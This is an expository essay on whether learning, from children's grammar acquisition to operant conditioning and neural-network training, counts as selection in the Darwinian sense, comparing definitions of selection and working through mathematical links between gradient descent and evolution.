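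Piattelli-Palmarini's later views somewhat weaken his generalization that biology has always replaced instruction with selection. Looking back on a debate he had organized in 1975 between Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget, he wrote that Piaget had been right to criticize standard Darwinism and right that pond snails can inherit traits their ancestors acquired. If acquired traits can be inherited, the generalization has at least one exception. By then Piattelli-Palmarini had also written a book with the philosopher Jerry Fodor against the theory of natural selection.

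### Grammar from usage

Michael Tomasello and other *usage-based* psychologists deny that children choose among innate parameter settings. They think children first learn particular phrases, such as "want more" or "throw it", and generalize across them later. In 1999 Nameera Akhtar tested this by teaching English-speaking children made-up verbs in sentences with un-English word order, such as "Elmo the car gopping". Four-year-olds nearly always used the new verbs in English order, but two- and three-year-olds often copied the order they had heard. If a single parameter had already fixed the order of verb and object for all verbs, the younger children should have used English order too.

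The children may have been copying to please the adult, and they did use English order some of the time. Comprehension tests also suggest that children know about word order earlier. In 2006 Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart found that 21-month-olds used word order to work out who was doing what to whom, even with a verb they had never heard.

Other critics think that statistics can replace inborn rules. Jenny Saffran and colleagues showed in 1996 that eight-month-old babies could pick out the "words" of an artificial language after hearing it for two minutes, apparently by noticing which syllables tend to follow one another. Yang tried a version of this method on real English speech to children. More than half of the words it proposed were not real words, and it missed more than three-quarters of the real ones. When he added the assumption that a word has only one main stress,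 it found 71 percent of the words, and about 74 percent of its guesses were right. This is good evidence that a statistical learner needs some constraint, but his is much more modest than a list of grammars.

### Networks trained on a child's share of words

Language models are the statistical side's strongest example, although the best-known ones are trained on thousands of times more words than any child hears. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. The organizers test the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and count how often a model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. They reported that the best entries in the first round outperformed some models trained on trillions of words.

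Such small models let researchers control a learner's input, which nobody could do with a child. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald deleted every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus of this size, and the model they trained on the rest still assigned higher probability to that word order than to scrambled versions. In 2025 Qing Yao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on sentences like "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". Their models still favored putting short phrases first after the researchers had removed the evidence for that order from these sentences. Children may also learn a rule from other kinds of sentences, so the absence of direct examples is weaker evidence for inborn knowledge than Chomsky's argument assumes.

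Nativists answer that the models fail on the cases that matter most. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested sentences such as "Which papers did you file without reading?", in which "papers" is the understood object of both verbs. Networks trained on about as much language as a child encounters did not master them, and one improved considerably when the researchers added examples, which suggests the ordinary input was too poor. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of speech to children and tested them on questions like Chomsky's example with "is". The networks' questions fitted the wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary, better than the right one.

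Chomsky has also argued that language models reveal nothing about human language because they would learn an impossible language just as easily. Julie Kallini and colleagues challenged this in 2024 by training small models on BabyLM text that had been shuffled or reversed in various ways. The models learned the more extreme distortions less well than English. Later results conflict. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to twelve languages and found that a small model could mostly, though not perfectly, tell real languages from impossible ones. The same year Imry Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir tried a wider range of languages and distortions and found that in most cases the model learned the real and distorted versions equally easily.

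The two sides disagree about how strong a learner's initial biases must be. An untrained network contains no list of grammars, so if it can learn most of English from about as many words as a child hears, a child might not need such a list either. The networks' failures on rare constructions suggest that children have something these networks lack. It could be a bias towards phrases, an understanding of what people mean, or a set of grammatical parameters, and the experiments don't distinguish between these.

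## General definitions of selection and the charge that they are too loose

Whether a child selects her grammar depends partly on what counts as selection. David Ellerman argues in *Four Ways from Universal to Particular* (2014) that a selectionist process starts with a varied set of alternatives that actually exist, then eliminates some and keeps or amplifies the rest. In his view, antibodies and Edelman's neuronal groups fit this description, but Chomsky's account of language acquisition does not. Forty parameters allow about a trillion grammars, but most of them need never exist anywhere. Calling parameter setting subset selection therefore treats possible grammars as if they already existed.

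Several philosophers and scientists have looked for one definition that covers genes, antibodies and behaviour together. They disagree mainly about whether selection requires copying.

### A schema with blanks to fill in

Darden and Cain wrote their definition for scientists who have to explain how one thing came to be adapted to another and want to know what a selection theory would need. They start with a set of things, the Ys, in an environment with a critical factor F. Some Ys have a property P and others lack it. Ys with P interact with the environment differently from Ys without it, and because of F, this difference benefits the Ys with P. Those Ys may then reproduce more, and the benefits may accumulate over many generations. In the textbook case, the Ys are peppered moths, P is a dark colour, and F is the soot on the trees, which hides dark moths from birds.

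The schema includes F because a difference can exist without bringing any benefit. Toads with longer tongues can catch insects from further away, but they gain nothing if insects are so plentiful that every toad eats enough.

Darden and Cain also separate benefit from reproduction. A grower who wants grapes with few seeds propagates the vines that are worst at producing seed, so these plants benefit from a reduced ability to reproduce. This separation lets the schema cover the brain, where a neuronal group that responds well becomes stronger but has no offspring. They suggest the wording "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement" for the last steps of the schema. They also mention "election", a term they take from Lederberg, as a name for theories without reproduction.

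The schema is loose, but it can expose a gap in a theory. When Darden and Cain applied it to Edelman's theory, they could not find values for P and F, because Edelman had not explained which features of a group's connections make it match a signal well. The schema also excludes induction, Darden and Cain's term for a preprogrammed response that is neither selection nor instruction. For example, bacteria given lactose start to make the enzymes that digest it. Biologists once called this "enzyme adaptation", but the bacteria already had the genes, and the sugar only switched them on. One could describe a child who sets a parameter after hearing an informative sentence in much the same way.

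### Replication, variation and interaction

The philosopher of biology David Hull thought copying was essential to selection. In 1980 he pointed out that Dawkins's replicators played two roles: they made copies of themselves, and they affected their own survival through the bodies they helped to build. Hull assigned the second role to what he called an interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In the moth example, the genes are the replicators and the moth is the interactor.

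Hull then tried to extend this scheme to learning, together with an immunologist and a behaviour analyst. In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) named replication, variation and environmental interaction as the three elements of selection. Replication must alternate with interaction, so that interaction causes the changes that arise during replication to be passed on unequally. In *Multiply concurrent replication*, Hull and Glenn (2004) defined selection as repeated cycles of the three processes "so structured that environmental interaction causes replication to be differential". If moths breed and vary while storms kill them at random, all three elements are present, but there is no selection because the storms do not favour any variant.

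The organism has a different role in each of their three cases. In evolution it is usually the organism that interacts with the environment. In the immune system the organism is only a container, because the cells and the antigens meet inside it. In operant learning the animal's behaviour interacts with things outside the animal, such as a lever, and changes its nervous system. An animal does not pass on to its young what it has acquired through its immune system or its behaviour. All three processes depend on repetition. Hull and colleagues add that all three are extremely wasteful, and they regard this waste as the main reason such processes can produce anything new.

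The definition applies easily to genes and to B cells, but it is hard to say what replicates when a pigeon learns to peck. Glenn and Madden (1995), in *Units of Interaction, Evolution, and Replication*, had already written that the unit of retention and replication in behaviour was unknown and suggested looking for it in the nervous system. Glenn and Field (1994), in *Functions of the environment in behavioral evolution*, distinguished why an animal made a particular response from why it has that operant at all. Sober drew a similar distinction between why Anna can read and why everyone in the room can.

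### What the commentators accepted

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the 2001 article with commentaries, several of which argued that its third case, operant conditioning, does not meet its definition. Grantham (2001), in *Do operant behaviors replicate?*, pointed out that if selection needs entities that reproduce and form lineages, then operant conditioning is not selection, because behaviours do not reproduce. Tonneau and Sokolowski (2001), in *Is operant selectionism coherent?*, agreed and thought that conditioning looks more like directed mutation, in which the environment influences which changes occur. Pepper and Knudsen argued that selection needs several replicators existing at the same time, whereas one bird's pecks occur one after another.

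*Which processes are selection processes?* (Okasha, 2001) raised a subtler problem. Whether a line of responses is evolving depends on how many responses count as one generation. Suppose a pigeon alternates between pecking left and right. If each peck is a generation, the lineage changes completely at every step. If each pair of pecks is a generation, every generation is half left and half right, and the lineage never changes. Births and deaths mark off generations of moths, but nothing marks off generations in a stream of pecks.

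One difficulty was that Hull and colleagues tied replication to information. Genes carry information in a sequence of letters. Eacker (2001), in *Selection and the unification of science*, thought that behaviour met all the other criteria but would fail this one if information must have a physical structure like that of genes. Leslie (2001), in *Selection in operant learning may fit a general model*, was more favourable and found that the account "readily fits" operant learning, which psychologists understand well even though they know little about its mechanism.

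Another commentator complained that the account covers responses but not stimuli. A pigeon can learn to peck a key when a light is green and ignore it when the light is red, and a theory only about pecks cannot describe what the bird has learned. Such a theory also does not cover Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a signal regardless of what they have done. The omission is odd because the account makes interaction with the environment one of its three elements.

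Counting stimuli among the things selected raises another difficulty. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, include Pavlovian learning and compare selection to a sieve. They cite an experiment in which Robert Rescorla gave two groups of rats the same pairings of a tone with a shock, but also gave one group shocks at other times. Only the rats whose shocks always came with the tone learned to connect the two. Simon and Hessen conclude that this relation between the events selected the tone from everything else around the rat. But Godfrey-Smith uses Pavlov's dogs as his example of learning that is not selection. Though the rats did come to respond to the tone and not to the smell of the box, the experiment doesn't show that a stock of associations competed. If picking out a stimulus is enough for selection, then when a locksmith cuts a key from an impression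 of a lock, the lock selects the key's shape.

Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) acknowledged in *At last*, their reply to commentators, that most of the commentators accepted their treatment of variation and interaction but not of replication. They wrote that the commentators thought the analysis might, with some reservations, fit genes and antibodies, but not operant learning. They added that selection is less straightforward than it may seem. Three years later Hull and Glenn called genes and antibodies relatively unproblematic and granted that operant learning posed "more serious problems", but they still defended it as selection.

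Other commentators thought the definition should not require replication. Skipper (2001), in *The causal crux of selection*, held that selection has no inherent connection with replication. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *The role of information and replication in selection processes*, argued that only some selection processes involve information and replication, so an abstract description meant to help researchers find selection in new areas should omit them. If he is right, Darden and Cain's schema suits that purpose better than Hull and colleagues' stricter definition.

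### Whether the Price equation is enough

Price's definition of selection is looser than Darden and Cain's. In a letter, he applied the idea even to tuning a radio. The aerial picks up many stations at once, but the loudspeaker plays only one of them. In terms of Price's flasks and beakers, each station has a flask, and all the beakers but one stay empty.

If selection is defined as any process with a nonzero covariance in Price's equation, one problem is that the answer depends on what one counts as the population. The equation holds for any pair of corresponding sets, so the population can be chosen in more than one way. In the earlier pigeon example, the chance of pecking the better key rises from 0.5 to an expected 0.525 after one peck. If the items are the two kinds of peck, the covariance accounts for the whole rise. If the pigeon is the only item and its chance of pecking the better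 key is its trait, the covariance is zero, as it always is for a single item, and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise. Both calculations are correct. The equation divides up the change once somebody has chosen a population, so it cannot show that the choice was sensible.

Another problem is that a trait can covary with survival by luck. Suppose a flock has two red birds and two blue ones, and lightning kills a blue one. With red scored as 1 and blue as 0, the average score rises from one half to two-thirds, and the covariance between colour and survival is positive. Yet being red did not help any bird survive. The palaeontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould used the word *sorting* for any difference in survival or reproduction, whatever caused it, and kept *selection* for one particular cause. Price wanted to exclude random draws, but a covariance calculated after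 the event does not show whether the draw was random or biased. Darden and Cain's schema excludes random draws because it requires P to *cause* the benefit.

### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's attack

A further question about causes is what exactly a process selected *for*. Sober illustrated this with a toy that has several layers, each with smaller holes than the one above. A child drops in balls of different sizes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy has selected green balls, but it selected them for being small.

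In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that Darwin's theory cannot draw this distinction. A frog that snaps at flies may also be snapping at small dark specks. If every small dark speck in its pond is a fly, both abilities help the frog equally, so which of them did natural selection favour? They thought the answer had to come from either a mind that has one of the two in view, as a breeder does, or laws about which traits win. Nature has no mind, and they doubted that such laws exist, since the value of a trait depends so much on circumstances.

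They drew a close parallel between natural selection and Skinner's theory of learning. In both, they said, variants arise at random and the environment filters them. They argued that Skinner's theory failed because it neglected the learner's mental structure, and that the theory of natural selection similarly neglects how an organism's genes and development limit which variants can arise.

The point about internal structure is partly right about Skinner, since the Brelands' raccoons and Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons did not vary their behaviour at random. But limits on variation don't prevent selection. Mutation in the germinal centre is also very uneven, and selection there still improves the antibodies.

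The critics' main reply to the argument about frogs was that selection for a trait depends on causes, and that causes can differ without a mind or a general law to distinguish them. Sober made this reply in 2010, as did the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals with good hearts survive because of the pumping. An experimenter could in principle test this by muffling the noise. If no frog has ever met a dark speck that wasn't a fly, then the difference between catching flies and catching dark specks has never affected a frog's survival, and evolution does not depend on which description we prefer.

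Fodor had made similar arguments before the book appeared, and Stevan Harnad answered them in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009). Harnad accepts that children could not learn Chomsky's universal grammar from what they hear, but he denies that the same is true of words. He thinks correlated features don't show that words are unlearnable, since learners can find out which features matter. He adds that natural selection remains the only viable explanation of how species got their heritable traits.

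Part of the argument still holds for learning. If a trainer rewards a pigeon only for pecking a yellow triangle, the rewards do not determine whether the bird will later peck a yellow circle or a red triangle. The trainer can find out by showing it both, but the result depends on how pigeons see and remember things as well as on the rewards, and Skinner's principles of reinforcement do not predict it.

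### Paradigm cases and marginal ones

Godfrey-Smith proposed in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. His approach descends from Richard Lewontin's, and *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* contrasts it with the approach of Dawkins and Hull. Godfrey-Smith's approach requires a population of causally connected individuals that vary, reproduce, and tend to resemble their parents, but it doesn't require replicators. For example, tall people can have tall children even though sexual reproduction doesn't copy anyone.

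Among populations that meet this minimum, some are better able than others to produce complex adaptations. Godfrey-Smith compares them by how faithfully offspring inherit, how much variation there is, and how far one individual's success reduces another's. He also considers whether small changes in an individual usually make small changes to its success, and whether differences in success come from the individuals themselves or from luck. A population that rates highly on all of these criteria is a paradigm Darwinian population. Others are marginal, and a flock in which survival depends on lightning strikes is very marginal.

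B cells in a germinal centre come close to the paradigm. They inherit their parents' genes, vary widely and compete for a limited supply of help. The graded view gives much less support to the brain theories, because in most accounts synapses and neuronal groups don't reproduce at all. At most, the paired dendritic spines that appear when a mouse learns a movement might count as marginal cases.

*Darwinizing Gaia* lowers the minimum further. It defends the idea that selection can work through differences in how long things persist, and it applies Hull's scheme to all life on Earth. Life as a whole is then a single interactor, and species are the replicators. Anyone who accepts this will have little trouble counting the strengthening of a synapse as selection.

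### The six theories side by side

Applied to the theories in the earlier sections, the five questions about a supposed case of selection have these answers:

| Theory | Population | Does variation come before feedback? | Is it blind? | Copying? | Does the cycle repeat on what it kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | B cells of one animal | Yes | Blind to the antigen, though more common at useful sites | Yes, cells divide | Yes, in germinal centres |
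| Operant behaviour | One animal's movements, spread over time | Yes | Partly; expecting food changes what it tries | None found | Yes, as in shaping |
| Campbell's theory of thought | Ideas, usually one at a time | Yes | Only in the sense that success is uncertain | No | Yes |
| Changeux's synapses | Synapses competing for one target | Yes | Yes, within limits set by genes | Not in the original theory | Once in the simplest version, more with later waves |
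| Edelman's neuronal groups | Groups that receive the same signals | Partly; some groups form during experience | At first, but not once learning begins | No | Yes, throughout life |
| Parameter setting | Possible grammars | Yes, at least as possibilities | Yes, the menu is the same for every child | No | Trials repeat, but the menu never grows |

In all six, feedback acts at least partly on existing differences. Jerne and Piattelli-Palmarini had this feature in mind when they contrasted selection with instruction, and it is a real similarity.

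The theories differ most clearly in whether they involve copying, which is certain only for antibodies. They also differ in whether new variants can arise. Parameter setting and the simplest version of Changeux's theory can only end with something from the original stock, whereas a trained pigeon, a thinker and a germinal centre can all reach results that were not in it. Their new variants arise in different ways. Mutation produces them in the germinal centre, while a thinker's knowledge shapes her next guess.

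### What copying explains

People who want to count learning as selection have trouble choosing a definition. One as loose as Price's includes learning, but it also includes tuning a radio and the process by which buried teeth and pottery survive while everything else decays. Of the six theories, only the theory of antibodies clearly meets a definition as strict as Hull's. That strictness may be arbitrary. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* defends the idea that cultural practices undergo natural selection, and notes that the usual objections succeed only if selection requires something like genetic replication.

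Richard Malott, a behaviour analyst, welcomed Hull and colleagues' account, but in *Operant Learning and Selectionism* he warned that finding parallels between fields can be a "vacuous exercise in categorization" and that a similar effect does not imply a similar mechanism. For example, a rat presses a lever more often if water follows at once, and a scholar might write more commentaries if journals published them a few months later, but only the scholar's behaviour requires language and planning. Malott thought that conditioning and evolution are similar in effect but not in mechanism. Catania (2001), in *Selection as a cause versus the causes of selection*, preferred to keep the word broad and classify the many kinds of selection, which avoids the dispute as long as people say which kind they mean.

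The kind of selection matters because copying can explain things that retention alone cannot. The philosopher Karen Neander, Sober's opponent here, argued that cumulative selection is the basic way adaptations arise from random variation. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), Sober agreed with her on this, though they disagreed about what else selection can explain.

Suppose that a million bacteria each divide once per generation and that an adaptation needs two mutations, each of which occurs once in a million divisions. If bacteria with only one of the mutations die, both must occur in the same division, which happens once in a trillion divisions, or about once in a million generations. If the first mutation is useful by itself, it arises after about one generation. If its carriers then double in number every generation while the others die off, they make up the whole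 population after about twenty generations, and the second mutation soon arises in one of them. But if the first mutant survives without multiplying, leaving only one descendant at a time, its line has only one chance in a million per generation of getting the second mutation. Other first mutants keep arising, about one per generation, and their lines survive too, so after a thousand generations there are about a thousand lines. One of them will probably get the second mutation soon after that, so the adaptation takes a little over a thousand generations instead of about twenty.

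Copying accounts for much of the speed with which random variation and selection can produce a complicated result. A theory without copying needs another explanation for that speed. One possibility is that very many variants are present from the start, as Changeux supposed. Another is that there are few pieces, as in parameter setting. A third is that the variation is not random, because the feedback indicates which change to make next.

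## Gradient descent on a single network

Gradient descent uses the error to compute which way each weight should move, which makes up for its lack of copying. An ordinary training run fails four of the five tests for a case of selection. The population has only one member, and it doesn't multiply. No variation comes before the feedback, because the new weights don't exist until the error has supplied the direction of the change. The step isn't blind, except in the weak sense that it may overshoot and make things worse. Training passes only the last test, because each step builds on the weights from the previous one.

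### A population of one

The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, one step of gradient descent raised a network's only weight from 1 to 1.8. If we treat the network as the single item and its weight as the trait, the covariance is zero, as it always is for a single item, and the whole rise of 0.8 falls in the transmission term. A network with a billion weights has a billion traits, and the covariance is zero for each. In Sober's terms, the change is entirely developmental.

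Developers can train a real population of networks. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models a method that trains many networks in parallel by gradient descent. At regular intervals, the method replaces some networks with copies of others, favouring those that perform well, and slightly changes training settings such as the learning rate. A version that Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017 replaces the worst performers most often. During copying, good networks leave more copies than bad ones, so the covariance is positive. Between copying rounds, each network changes on its own, so the transmission term accounts for all of the change.

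*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* argues that selection doesn't need a population. It sets three conditions: something varies randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Stochastic gradient descent meets all three on this account. The random batches make the weights vary, the steps shrink near an optimum, so good weights last longer, and a small learning rate keeps successive states alike.

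The paper concedes that the gradient biases the variation but considers this acceptable, since breeders also control the variation in their animals' offspring. The parallel is imperfect because a breeder chooses the parents and then has to wait for useful mutations, whereas the gradient determines what the next change will be. The randomness may not matter much. In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the whole training set at every step, with no random batches, and matched the usual method's performance once they had added other measures against overfitting, so their training worked without meeting the first condition. A marble in a bowl that somebody keeps shaking also meets all three conditions, since it moves at random, a little at a time, and spends most of its time near the bottom.

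### Looking for a population inside the network

The weights have no growth factor of the kind that Gardner requires of a fitness, although their number makes them the obvious candidates for selection. Selection multiplies the abundance of each type by such a factor, so if two types have the same advantage and one is ten times as common, it gains ten times as much. Gradient descent adds an amount to each weight that depends on the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, whatever the weight's current size. Given equal slopes, a weight of 10 and a weight of 0.1 change by the same amount.

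Groups of weights are more promising. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent, in networks with more weights than they need, as a selective force that amplifies weight patterns that reduce the error and diminishes others. A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in succession, each of size u. The strength of this pathway is u × u. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as the pathway gets stronger. The loss then falls at the rate g × u as either weight grows, so a step with learning rate η turns each weight into u(1 + ηg). The strength of the pathway becomes

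u² × (1 + ηg)²

The pathway's strength grows by the same factor at each step whatever its current size, as a population does. Suppose pathway A starts with a strength of 0.04 and pathway B with 0.01, but B is twice as useful. If ηg is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, A grows by a factor of 1.21 per step and B by 1.44. After ten steps A has reached about 0.27 and B about 0.38. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed in 2013 that in networks of this kind without the non-linear functions, the strengths follow an S-shaped curve, like the frequency of a favourable gene as it spreads.

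This is a fair example of selection in Price's sense. The pathways exist before any data arrive, they differ at random, and they compete, because once one pathway has removed an error, nothing is left to make the others grow. But the calculation leaves out the change within each pathway. In image-recognition networks, the first layer starts as random noise and ends up responding to edges and patches of colour, so training changes what the pathways detect as well as how much they contribute to the output. How much it changes them depends on the set-up. In 2018, Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues described what they called "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values and training mostly recombines responses that the random network already had. Image networks they trained this way did worse than ordinary ones. The lottery-ticket experiments don't show how much of ordinary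 training is selection of this kind.

Another proposal treats the training examples as the population. *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) describes each example as an individual and the gradient it produces as selective pressure. Examples do differ in how much they influence the weights. If a network's only weight is 1, and two examples with an input of 1 have targets of 4 and 0, then their squared errors have slopes of −6 and 2. The average is −2, so the weight rises, moving the output toward the first target and away from the second. But the update doesn't change how many copies of each example are in the training set. The paper itself describes standard training as lacking competition among examples and proposes to add it.

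The last candidate population is the set of networks that other random starting weights could have produced. In 2020 Chris Mingard and colleagues estimated how common various behaviours are among random networks that fit the training data, and found that gradient descent tended to reach the common ones. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. On very small image tasks, these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent.

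Chiang's procedure is selection because it draws networks at random and keeps one that fits the data. Gradient descent makes its network by adjusting the weights, even if the result does the task equally well. The two methods also don't always give similar results. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found in 2024 that widening a network improved its performance on new images when they trained it by gradient descent, but not when they drew its weights at random. More basically, gradient descent on a single network has no other networks to select from. The others are only possibilities, like the trillion grammars that forty parameters allow.

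### Blind mutations that average out to a gradient

Selection and gradient descent are mathematically related, even though an ordinary training run does not select from a population of networks. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) starts with a blind procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a network and compares the loss before and after. If the loss has not risen, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss has risen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βd), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old weights.

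To see how a direction emerges, consider a mutation and its exact opposite, which are equally likely. If the mutations are small, one of them lowers the loss by some amount d and the other raises it by about d. The procedure always keeps the first and keeps the second with a probability of about 1 − βd. The two moves almost cancel, but a fraction βd/2 of the helpful one is left over. Averaging over all possible mutations gives

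average change in the weights = −(βσ²/2) × ∇U

where ∇U is the gradient of the loss and σ is the standard deviation of the mutations. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. When the procedure accepts no mutation that raises the loss, the average move is still straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine curve. The average over 1,000 independent runs closely followed the path of gradient descent, as did the average over 100 runs for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. Single runs scattered around that path, and under a test that sometimes accepted harmful mutations, they bore little resemblance to it. The match also depends on small mutations. With larger ones the network can still learn, but along a different path, and with very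 large ones it does not learn in any reasonable time.

The blind procedure is a case of variation and selective retention, with two variants at each step, the old weights and the mutated ones. Whitelam and colleagues stress that it doesn't need a population of networks. But it does need to try out changes, and gradient descent doesn't. If a thousand blindfolded walkers on a hillside each take a random step and go back if it led uphill, their average position moves straight down the hill. Someone who can see the slope takes the same route, so the route alone doesn't show that she is stepping at random.

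### The replicator equation as a climb

A second link starts from the replicator equation, which describes how the shares of different types in a population change. If we treat a population's make-up as a point and its mean fitness as the height there, natural selection resembles a climb. Whether the population moves in the steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) compares two measures.

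Under the ordinary metric, a rise from 1 to 2 percent of the population is as large as a rise from 50 to 51 percent. The other metric, which biologists call the Shahshahani metric and statisticians call the Fisher metric, divides the square of each change by the type's current share, so the squared length of the first rise is fifty times that of the second. Under this metric, the replicator equation gives the direction of steepest ascent. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) states the result for types with fixed payoffs, and *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) gives a version for a continuous range of types without mutation.

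The choice of measure affects how fast a rare type grows and whether an absent one can grow at all. Suppose two types have payoffs of 0.2 and 0.1. Under the ordinary measure, the better type's share rises at a rate of 0.05 whatever its current size, even if the type is absent. Under the replicator equation, the rate is 0.025 when the type makes up half the population, about 0.001 when it makes up 1 percent, and zero when it is absent. The steepest climb in the special geometry therefore keeps the most basic limit on selection, that it cannot increase a type that is absent. Gradient descent on a network's weights usually uses the ordinary measure, and a weight that starts at zero can grow.

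The climb can also fail when fitness depends on which other types are around. Harper and Safyan note that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, the shares can circle endlessly without getting any higher. Even where the result holds, it shows only that selection changes the make-up of a population by a kind of gradient ascent, so other kinds of gradient ascent may not be selection.

### One small step, taken both ways

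A network with one weight, w, illustrates the comparison. Its loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and its fitness is e^(−loss). The weights in a large population of such networks initially follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so most are between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks multiply in proportion to their fitness, without mutation.

Multiplying the normal curve by the fitness gives another normal curve. Its centre is a compromise between the old centre, 0, which counts with a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and the optimum, 1, which counts with a weight of 2 because of the curvature of the loss. The new mean is

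(100 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.0196

A single network has a weight of 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01. The slope of the loss is −2, so one step of gradient descent moves the weight to 0.02.

The results are nearly equal because the population's variance acts as the learning rate. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) derives the general rule that selection moves a narrow population's mean by its variance times the slope of fitness. The results differ when the population is wide and the gradient step is large. The mean of a population with a variance of 1 moves to 0.67, while a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves to 2, where the loss is as high as it was at the start.

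Over many rounds, the two paths also separate because selection reduces the variance, here from 0.01 to 0.0098 in the first round, which slows further selection. Blind mutations can restore the lost variance.

| Rounds | Selection alone | Selection with mutation | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.183 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.862 | 0.867 |

With a steady supply of mutations, the mean weight of a breeding population and the weight of a single network trained by gradient descent follow almost the same path. Before the first round of selection, about 42 percent of the population already had weights above 0.0196, and selection moved the mean by multiplying those networks. The whole change therefore falls under the covariance term of the Price equation. For the single network, the whole change falls under the transmission term, because no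 network had a weight of 0.02 until the gradient step produced it. Mutations in the population were as likely to lower a weight as to raise it, while the gradient step could move the weight in only one direction.

### A learning rate in place of a population

Frank generalizes the rule by writing any change in the average traits of a population as Mf + b + ξ, where f is the slope of fitness on the traits, M is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances, b is the change within individuals, and ξ is random noise. As variation in the population shrinks, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and Frank applies the same formula to a single set of weights. Newton's method and the training method Adam also fit the formula, each with a different M.

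Something has to replace M, because a single network is a population of one and has no variance. Otwinowski and LaMont state that selection stops in that case. In the example above, without mutation, a variance of zero would leave the mean at 0 forever. To get the gradient step, one has to replace the variance with a learning rate of 0.01. Frank regards this as legitimate because the formula needs only the numbers in M, wherever they come from. That is true of the arithmetic, but in a population those numbers measure differences among individuals, whereas in training the developer chooses them. Frank calls the law, at this stage, "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

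In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that a formula of this kind can split an algorithm into parts without showing which evolutionary process, if any, would carry them out. He also objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their test for mutations from the physics of heat, which gives biologists no reason to think that populations behave that way. His own derivation starts with a large asexual population in which mutations are blind and fitness doesn't depend on how common a type is.

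He then follows one lineage in it. The lineage starts as a single individual, so selection has nothing to choose from in the first generation. Mutation then gives the descendants a variance of μ². In the next generation, selection moves their mean by μ² times the slope of the logarithm of fitness. In the generation after that, it moves the mean by 2μ² times the slope, and the shifts keep growing as the variance increases. To keep the variance small enough for the formulas to hold, Grimmer repeatedly narrows his attention to a randomly chosen part of the lineage. Each narrowing shifts the mean by a random amount, and this is the model's genetic drift. For the lineage's variance to stay constant, as a constant learning rate requires, the random shifts must have a variance of exactly μ² in each generation.

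With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving lineage. The random batch of examples corresponds to an environment that changes from one generation to the next. Several versions of Newton's method also do this, but Adam needs a change to how it carries over momentum from earlier steps.

This is the most careful of the proposed links between gradient descent and evolution, and its requirements are clear. An ordinary training run doesn't add the prescribed noise, and noise from the choice of batches generally has a different pattern. Even if a run did add it, the computer would hold only one set of weights, which represents the average of a lineage whose members it doesn't simulate. The gradient replaces their births and deaths. A biologist could use such a run to study evolution even though nothing in the computer had evolved.

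### What blindness costs

The bridges connect average paths but don't show much about how much work it takes to follow them, which is where the two methods differ most. If the loss is shaped like a round bowl, with N weights and the network at a distance R from the bottom, only one direction points straight to the bottom. The downhill part of a random step is therefore typically only about 1/√N of the step's length, or a thousandth for a million weights. The rest of the step moves the network sideways, up the curved wall of the bowl. The step brings the network closer to the bottom only if it is shorter than about 2R/√N, and then only by some fraction of R/N.

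Ingo Rechenberg, a German engineer who was among the first to use artificial evolution for design, worked out the best case in the early 1970s. With the ideal step size, and keeping only improvements, each trial closes on average about 0.2/N of the remaining distance. Halving the distance therefore takes roughly 3.4 × N trials, or about 25,000 for the larger network that Whitelam and colleagues tested and over three billion for a network with a billion weights. Gradient descent can compute all the slopes with about as much computation as a few trials, and in this bowl one step of the right size reaches the bottom.

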